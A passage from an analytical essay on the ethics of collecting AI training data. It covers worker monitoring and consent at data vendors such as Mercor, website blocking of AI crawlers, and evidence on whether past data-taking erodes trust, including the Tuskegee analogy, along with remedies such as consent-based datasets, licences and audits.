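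At least seven class actions followed the breach, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident database. Mercor kept growing after the breach, and its clients evidently still wanted the data. Lawsuits may therefore put more pressure on the company to protect workers' records than the market does.

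### Files that belong to employers

The OECD's entry also includes a complaint that Mercor collected "proprietary data" from contractors and may have infringed intellectual property rights. The entry doesn't name any employer or document, but the claim is plausible because AI companies want examples of real work, and most real work belongs to an employer.

In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload actual documents from their past and present jobs, after removing confidential and personal details. Contractors therefore have to make a difficult legal judgement about what is confidential. An accountant might delete every customer's name from a spreadsheet but leave in a pricing formula, without realising that the employer regards it as a trade secret.

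Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has argued that the knowledge in an employee's head belongs to the employee. This is a good defence of a lawyer who uses 20 years of experience to write a rubric, but it doesn't cover a contract that the lawyer copied from a firm's files.

Some people do data work at night on top of a full-time job. If they use the same computer for both, monitoring software could take a screenshot that includes an email or document from the day job, even if they never upload any of their employer's material. The vendor would then hold a record that neither the employer nor its customers agreed to share, though the vendor may not want it and the worker may not notice.

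The contractor, who was paid $100 for the task, has the most to lose. An employer that finds its spreadsheet in a training set may struggle to show which model was trained on it, but it may know exactly who had access to the file and could dismiss or sue that person.

### Whether workers consent to monitoring

Someone who needs a job can still consent to monitoring if the vendor explains it before hiring, just as the woman in Nairobi in the earlier example could consent to selling her voice recordings. European regulators, however, generally doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring, because they may lose their jobs if they refuse. Employers there usually need another legal basis.

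The case that workers validly consented is much weaker when a vendor introduces monitoring after they have started. A contractor who gave up other work for the project then has to accept the software or lose the income. This choice is close to the threat alleged in the lawsuit over Mercor's explicit scripts.

Consent to monitoring covers only the purposes that the vendor disclosed. A worker who agrees to screenshots as proof of hours hasn't agreed to let a client see them or an AI use them to score her. People can consent to the risk that their data will be stolen if they know what the vendor keeps and for how long. An applicant may accept that risk if she thinks Mercor will delete her passport scan the next day, but not if she thinks the company will store it for years.

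Vendors could make it easier for workers to refuse screenshots. Workers who dislike them could accept a fixed price per task, so the vendor would not need to check their hours. The vendor would still have to look for copied answers, but it could ask about the work in a short call instead of watching the whole screen. Calls would cost more than software, and workers on fixed prices might lose money on slow tasks. Letting workers choose between the two arrangements would at least show how many mind the monitoring.

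### What confidentiality agreements keep from the public

Sama's contracts typically included confidentiality agreements that discouraged workers from discussing the footage. The public learned about the footage because some workers talked to journalists anyway. The people in it had little chance of finding out that workers were watching the recordings, since the review took place in Nairobi and Meta's terms described it only in general language.

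Such agreements also protect the people in the recordings. Without one, a labeller might feel free to describe a recognisable couple to friends, or to post a picture as the Roomba labellers did. That justifies forbidding workers from sharing images or identifying anyone, but not stopping them from telling a regulator, a doctor or a journalist that they regularly see people undressing.

A company can claim that wider secrecy protects its products, and sometimes it does. A competitor might learn something from a detailed list of the objects Meta wants its glasses to recognise. It would learn almost nothing from knowing that bathrooms appear in the footage, but a customer who knew this might decide not to buy the glasses.

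Records about workers themselves raise less of a conflict, because the privacy at stake is the workers' own. Much of what the public knows about Mercor's records comes from hackers and lawsuits. A vendor could publish a list of what it collects, who can see it and when it deletes each item, without revealing any client's name or any task.

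## How past taking affects trust in data collection now

People trust a company when they are willing to rely on it even though it could harm them, because they believe it won't. They can also rely on a company they don't trust. For example, a voice actor may sell recordings to a company she thinks is crooked because her contract forbids cloning her voice and she can afford to sue.

Other people hand over data because they see no alternative. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), Draper and Turow use the term digital resignation for what happens when people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow consider it a rational response to surveillance, and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it. For example, when a privacy setting takes ten minutes to find, people learn not to look for it.

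People who trust a company with their data and people who are resigned to its data collection behave alike until somebody gives them a real choice. Suppose 100 members of a social network know that it trains AI on their posts, and all of them stay. If the network then adds a button that lets them refuse without penalty, and 60 press it, most of those 60 had probably been resigned.

Before chatbots were widely used, three in five Americans were already resigned to having no control over the data marketers held about them, according to a University of Pennsylvania finding reported by Fortune (2015). In a later survey report excerpted by The Living Library, 80% of respondents agreed that what companies know from their online behaviour can harm them.

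It is hard to infer trust in AI companies from people's use of AI. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons use AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports that a third of chatbot users tell chatbots things they keep from other people. Those users may trust the company behind the chatbot, or may just find it easier to confide in software than in people they know. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it gains from alarming people.

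A lack of protest is also weak evidence of trust. In an interview published by the University of Sydney, Draper said that feeling powerless over privacy can discourage people from acting, alone or together.

### How past taking could lower trust

The claim that past taking makes it harder to collect data honestly today depends on three premises:

1. People know that companies took data without asking.
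2. They carry the blame over to companies that now ask and pay.
3. The resulting loss of trust changes what they do.

People can lose trust because their data was taken only if they know about it, and some groups are much more likely to know than others. Many novelists could look up their own books in The Atlantic's list of pirated titles, but most of the people whose faces were in MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's withdrawn dataset, probably never found out.

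News of a large company's data plans can spread widely. The privacy group noyb, which opposes Meta's use of personal data for AI, commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. noyb's *Only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports that almost 75% of them had heard that Meta planned to train AI on users' data. But the survey asked about a current plan, and people who know about that may never have heard of Books3 or Clearview.

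### Websites that block AI crawlers

Website owners have reacted more visibly than anyone else. They can refuse crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore this request, though the major search engines follow it.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains back to 2016. These domains had supplied text to three open training collections, including C4, which The Washington Post made searchable. The researchers measured the text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted a site as closed if it fully barred at least one major AI developer or web archive.

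Sites that closed themselves to crawlers through robots.txt supplied about 1% of the tokens in the three collections in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among large news sites from 3% to nearly 45%. Terms of service were stricter, and restricted the use of 45% of C4. Many sites' terms forbade what their robots.txt files allowed.

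Most of the increase came just after OpenAI and Google introduced separate names for their AI crawlers in 2023. The timing fits the idea that owners objected once they knew about the copying, but this was also the first time they could block these crawlers by name without disappearing from search results.

Owners did not treat all crawlers alike.

| Crawler's operator | Share of tokens from C4's largest sites that barred it, April 2024 |
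|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google, for AI | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
| Google, for search | 1.0% |

Website owners probably blocked OpenAI most often because ChatGPT had made it famous. If they had blocked companies for their past conduct, Meta should have been among the most blocked because of Cambridge Analytica. Many sites also blocked Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, non-profit archives whose copies AI developers had used. The developers' behaviour therefore also harmed historians and other researchers who use the archives.

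*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, 9.1% blocked Anthropic's and 8.9% blocked Google's. The rates for the three companies were much closer together than in 2024. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but website owners may have moved from blocking OpenAI to blocking AI training in general. Some may just have pasted in a ready-made list of crawlers.

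Site owners who block AI crawlers seem to be bargaining as well as expressing distrust. A publisher that wants to be paid would block even a company it trusted. The proportion of pages that block Google's search crawler, which brings them readers, stayed stable from 2023 to 2025. Only about 6% of sites blocked the crawlers that fetch a page to answer a user's question. Among the thousand most popular sites, which have the most to sell, 25.2% blocked OpenAI's training crawler. Some news sites block every well-known AI crawler except the one whose owner has paid for a licence.

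Website owners make these decisions, not the people who wrote the pages. A forum's members may not know that its owner has blocked OpenAI, or may have wanted a block that the owner refused.

Blocking crawlers doesn't always work. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found scrapers respect robots.txt only selectively. A site owner who discovers that a crawler has ignored the file has a much more recent reason for distrust than Books3.

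### Photographers who stopped uploading

*Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), a study of photographers, comes closer to isolating the effect of having one's work taken. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash, a website that offers about six million free photographs and illustrations, released a dataset of 25,000 images for AI research. Photographers whose pictures were in the dataset then left the site at a higher rate than usual and uploaded new pictures much more slowly.

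The photographers' withdrawal from Unsplash is good evidence that people change what they do when they learn that AI developers will use their work. It is little evidence of whether they blame other companies, because Unsplash was the company responsible. A photographer who stopped uploading there might still have sold pictures to a company that asked her.

Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, and the paper points to economic interest, so the motive may not have been distrust. Someone who gives away pictures to attract paying clients has less reason to do so if a company can use the pictures commercially without sending her any clients, even if the company is honest.

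### Surveys and experiments on sharing data

YouGov surveyed 1,002 to 1,123 adults online in each of six European Union countries from 11 to 18 November 2026. Depending on the country, 73% to 87% opposed technology companies using personal data to train AI without asking first, even if people could opt out later (Palstra, 2026, *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech*). In the same poll, 52% to 72% did not trust companies such as Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to protect their data when developing AI.

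People vs Big Tech, a campaign group fighting a proposed change to European data law, paid for the poll and chose the questions. The question about permission also doesn't measure how many people would agree if a company asked to use their data, and someone who objects to having it taken may still be happy to share it.

*Hybrid Panels* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people would join a survey panel that combined people with AI. The descriptions of the panel varied in pay, sensitivity of the data and autonomy of the AI. People were much more likely to say they would take part when the pay was high, the data was harmless and the AI had little autonomy. When the pay was low, the data sensitive and the AI highly autonomous, fewer were willing, but a notable share still were.

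The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a platform where people answer questions for money, so the sample excluded anyone who distrusts data collection enough to stay off it. Participants in the experiment also only said what they would do, and some might change their minds if they had to give their medical history on a real form.

Payment can also change what people consider normal. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) reports that the existence of data marketplaces can make people more willing to share for a low price. If users learn that their data is for sale anyway, accepting a few dollars may be another form of resignation rather than a sign of greater trust. The first of the paper's studies asked X users about giving data to university researchers, whom they may trust more than an AI company.

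Explaining how an AI system works seems to do little to make people more willing to share their data. Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*, asked 240 people to imagine sharing data with an online service. Some read about a fully transparent AI system and others about an opaque one, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to share. People who trusted AI more in general were more willing, especially when the system was transparent. Privacy concerns made no significant difference.

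Those results only weakly support the premise that trust affects behaviour. The researchers could assign people to a transparent or an opaque system, but they couldn't assign them to trust AI. People who already like technology may both trust AI more and share more.

A firm guarantee may matter more than an explanation. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people could bid for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the label's economic value to them. People who chose AI personalisation were willing to pay more than the label was worth, although in theory they should have paid less than others. According to the paper, real labels may not have the same effect, because few can promise that a leak will never happen.

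Together, these experiments show that people respond to money, risk and guarantees. None of them tested whether people who have just learned about pirated books or scraped faces become less willing to sell data to a different company, so there is still no direct evidence that people carry blame over from one company to another. The best evidence comes from medicine.

### What happened after the Tuskegee disclosure

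The Tuskegee syphilis study ran from 1932 until a journalist exposed it in 1972. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2016; final version 2018), Alsan and Wanamaker tried to measure how the news affected people who had not been in the study.

Black men's health could have changed after 1972 for many reasons, so the economists compared older black men with white men or black women, the years before the disclosure with the years after, and places near Tuskegee with places farther away, all at the same time. They expected the news to matter most to people who resembled the victims and lived near them.

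Suppose, using invented numbers, that after 1972 black men near Tuskegee make two fewer doctor visits a year, while white men there make half a visit fewer. The gap between them has grown by one and a half visits. If the gap grew by half a visit far from Tuskegee, where national changes in health care also applied, the estimated effect of living close is one fewer visit a year for black men.

For each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, black men made 1.29 fewer visits a year relative to white men and 0.97 fewer relative to black women, a fall of 20–30% from the earlier average. The drop was concentrated among men with less education and lower incomes, who had more in common with the victims. Black men also became less likely to enter hospital but stayed longer when they did, perhaps because they arrived with more advanced disease.

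Alsan and Wanamaker first estimated that the disclosure shortened black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, then raised the figure to 1.5 in the final version of their paper. The first estimate would account for about 35% of the 3.94-year gap between white and black men at that age in 1980.

They also checked whether something else had caused the pattern. The pattern did not appear when they compared white men with white women, or black women with white women. When they replaced Tuskegee with other places in the data, the effect was smaller in 92–98% of cases. Black men who lived nearer to Tuskegee also expressed more distrust of doctors in a national survey. But the survey was from 1998, so it can't show that these men had trusted doctors more before 1972.

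In his 2024 reanalysis, *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, the economist Robert Kaestner argues that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods. He finds no credible evidence that the disclosure raised black men's mortality, though he accepts that such an abuse could plausibly have made black people distrust doctors. His criticism most weakens the estimate of lost years of life, which depends on more causal steps than the fall in visits.

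Evidence about research is a closer match for data collection than evidence about treatment. *Scoping Review of Barriers and Facilitators to Recruitment of Black People* looked at why black cancer patients do or don't give blood and tissue samples to researchers. Common obstacles were distrust of researchers' intentions and uncertainty about how they would use the samples. Several of the studies it covers attributed the distrust largely to Tuskegee. If that is right, people held the abuse against researchers who had no part in it, as the premise that blame carries over requires.

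Distrust doesn't always lead to refusal. Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, describes a project that used separate sets of questions to measure people's willingness to join medical research and their fear of being treated as guinea pigs. Black respondents were more afraid than white respondents but about as willing to take part.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. The Tuskegee researchers let men die, while most people whose posts or photographs a company scraped suffered no injury they could point to, so scraping should cause less distrust. But people who avoid doctors can harm their health, whereas someone who declines to record sentences for $20 loses only $20. Even a small loss of trust may therefore be enough to make people refuse an AI company.

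In the study, the reaction was strongest among people who resembled the victims, so novelists, illustrators and voice actors may become much warier of data collection than the general public. The professional photographers on Unsplash fit this pattern.

### Other explanations for distrust

People may refuse to supply data for reasons unrelated to past taking, such as fear for their jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, and 41% of those with jobs were somewhat or very worried about losing work or hours to AI. An illustrator with that worry might refuse to help train an image model even if its developer had never copied a picture without permission.

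General distrust of technology companies is another possible explanation. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons dislike the big AI companies. Some of this distrust must predate AI training, since many Americans already felt resigned to marketers having their data in 2015. Past taking of data could still have contributed, because Facebook's experiment on users' emotions had become public in 2014.

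Data vendors also give people reasons for distrust that are unrelated to scraping by developers. Katya, the former marketing writer, closed Mercor's page because an AI was going to interview her on camera. Hackers may have stolen contractors' identity documents from Mercor, which gives those contractors reason to distrust the company even if they have never heard of Books3.

These explanations lead to different predictions about the same person.

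| Main cause | Who would refuse most | What would make them more willing |
|---|---|---|
| Past taking | People who learn that a company took their own work, even when a new company asks | Proof that the new company never did this |
| Fear for jobs | People asked to train a model in their own occupation | A task in a field where they don't work |
| Distrust of technology companies | People who also refuse these companies data for other purposes | A request from a hospital or university |
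| Vendors' conduct | People who have worked for a vendor or know someone who has | Guaranteed hours, clear terms and prompt pay |

An experiment could separate them. Researchers could offer 4,000 people a real, paid task, such as recording an hour of speech. Before the offer, people would be randomly split into four equal groups to read a true account of past scraping, an article about AI and jobs, an article about a vendor that cut its workers' pay, or something unrelated. Half of each group would get the offer from a well-known AI company and half from a new one with no history.

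People would be blaming the right company if the account of scraping reduced acceptance only for the well-known company, and blaming the other company too if it reduced acceptance equally for both. The researchers would need to count completed recordings, since people's survey answers often differ from what they do when money is involved. They would also need to recruit outside platforms like Prolific, or they would miss the most distrustful people again.

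Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence supports a modest version of the claim. People who know that a company has used their work react, and website owners have reacted on a large scale. But money, job fears and older distrust could each explain much of the reaction, and vendors still find plenty of applicants. Distrust would still matter to a vendor that receives 5,000 applications for 200 places if the people who stay away differ from those who apply.

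### How selective refusal distorts data

Suppose a company asks two groups of 1,000 people to compare chatbot answers. In the group that trusts AI companies more, 60% agree to take part, compared with 30% in the other group. The less trusting group is half of the people asked but a third of those who take part (300 of 900).

This difference in participation can reverse a result. Suppose 60% of the first group prefers confident answers to cautious ones, but only 35% of the second group does. Then 47.5% of everyone the company asked prefers confident answers, compared with 51.7% of those who agreed to take part. A developer that trained a model on the participants' choices would make it more confident, against the wishes of most of the people asked.

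The company can correct for the missing people by counting each answer from the second group twice, which brings the result back to 47.5%. But that works only if the people who agreed resemble the people in their group who refused. Suppose half of the second group is very wary and agrees only 10% of the time, while the other half agrees 50% of the time. The overall rate is still 30%, but very wary people make up just a sixth of the participants from that group, and counting every answer twice doesn't change that share.

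The company could fix this if it knew who was wary, but the people who object most strongly are also the least likely to fill in a questionnaire about their objections. Hiring more people from the same pool would only make the company more certain of a wrong figure.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared how reputable news sites and sites that spread misinformation used robots.txt files, which ask crawlers not to collect their pages, from September 2023 to May 2025. The reputable sites kept extending these requests to new AI crawlers, while the misinformation sites mostly did nothing. Developers that respect the requests will therefore collect a growing proportion of misinformation unless they filter the text or pay for licences, while ignoring the requests gets them better news but gives publishers another reason to distrust them.

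Higher pay can bring back some people who refuse, but it can also attract people who lie about who they are. Sony found this when it tried to build an image collection with everyone's consent.

### Asking first and allowing withdrawal

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony's AI research division published it in Nature. Researchers can use it to test whether a system works worse for some groups than for others. Seven well-known datasets used for such tests had been withdrawn by their makers.

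Three vendors recruited the participants. Sony told the vendors to disclose the main facts, including the risks, the pay and the plan to publish the pictures, before anyone put time into the project. Participants had to pass a short English test to show they could understand the forms. Sony also banned referral bonuses, which might have put pressure on people. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. Participants can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the money, and Sony has promised to replace any pictures they withdraw.

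The vendors delivered 28,703 pictures for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Checking, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was $74 per published picture, or $383 per person, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it. Sony's method is affordable for a test but much less so for training a large model, since even at $10.75 a picture, a collection the size of MS-Celeb-1M would cost more than $100 million.

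Sony dropped 5,855 pictures from the collection, about a fifth of the total, because of problems with consent or copyright forms, and another 3,848 because it suspected that the person who sent them was not the person in them. The team then searched online by hand for pictures of 400 of the 2,017 remaining people and found pictures of 14. It removed those 14 people, though some may have been genuine participants who had posted their own photographs.

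Xiang and colleagues suspect that their well-meant effort to include older people encouraged fraud. Older people were hard to recruit, so vendors offered more money for their pictures. This gave others a reason to submit photographs of older people found on the web. A signed form is therefore weak evidence of consent if nobody checks who signed it.

Asking people first is the most direct remedy for taking their pictures without consent, because nobody's picture is supposed to be in the collection unless they agreed. FHIBE doesn't show that asking restores trust, though. Everyone in it was already willing to deal with a vendor, and the team didn't measure how many people refused because of other companies' past conduct.

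Withdrawing data also works better when the data is used for testing than for training. Sony can replace a picture in its collection, but a trained model keeps what it has learned, as the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) warns. *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation* recommends that developers at least promise to leave the data of anyone who withdraws out of future training. A company that promised complete withdrawal and couldn't deliver it would lose more trust than one that promised less.

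### Licences and opt-outs

A licence gives a newspaper money and a contract it can enforce, so the newspaper can deal with a developer without having to trust it. This resolves the complaint of whoever owns the rights, but not the complaints of the newspaper's reporters or the people in its photographs.

A licence can get a developer past a website's blocks, since some sites make exceptions for companies that pay. Licences may also improve the mix of data, because the sites that block crawlers most actively tend to be reputable. But if only the largest publishers get offers, small sites and individual writers could feel that a company pays only those who can afford to sue.

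Opt-outs are cheaper for companies but fix less. According to Freshfields (2025), the Cologne court that allowed Meta to train on public posts found that an average user could object easily and that six weeks' notice was enough. That may be true of users who heard about Meta's plans, but the quarter of German users in noyb's survey who had not heard of them could hardly have objected.

Only 7% of users in that survey wanted Meta to use their data. Some of the other 93% may not have cared, but Meta can't claim that users who didn't object were enthusiastic. An opt-out also does little for people who don't expect their choice to matter. Companies could reach some of them by confirming each objection and stating which future models it covers.

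### Telling workers who the client is

Data workers have a different complaint, because a company asked and paid them but didn't tell them who the client was or what the work was for. Vendors could address this by naming the client and the purpose before a worker accepts a project. If a client has a good reason for secrecy, the vendor could still describe the purpose and rule out specific uses, such as weapons or surveillance.

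Telling people what their work will be used for, and by whom, could increase participation in some cases. In Chandler and Kapelner's study, workers labelled more images when they knew they were helping cancer researchers. But disclosure could reduce participation if people dislike the purpose or distrust the client. For example, an illustrator might well refuse if a vendor told her that her drawings would train an image generator.

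That refusal would hurt the vendor, but it would not mean the repair had failed. Disclosure lets people who trust the client agree for good reasons and lets the others leave before doing any work. It would not address data already taken without consent, or stop a vendor from cutting pay halfway through a project.

### Audits of where data came from

These repairs do little for an honest company if the public can't tell it from a dishonest one. Any developer can say it asked for permission, and as in the market for data work, people who can't check such claims have reason to discount them all. This is one way companies that did nothing wrong could come to share the blame for past taking.

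Outside auditors could check the claims. Longpre and colleagues ran a similar check on C4 and two other collections, but only because anyone can download them. The makers of frontier models mostly keep their training data secret. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) lists limited transparency about the sources of training data among the problems facing copyright law.

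An auditor could inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the shares that were given with consent, licensed, taken from open websites or taken from pirated copies. To check a vendor, the auditor could call a random sample of the people who supposedly agreed and ask what they thought they were agreeing to. If 5% of a collection's 100,000 contributors had never really consented, a sample of 200 would include about ten such people.

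The auditor would have to be independent of the company paying for the audit and free to publish bad results. Audits would probably lower trust in some developers at first, because several have used pirated books. But they would give people a reason to treat those developers differently from a company that had asked for permission.
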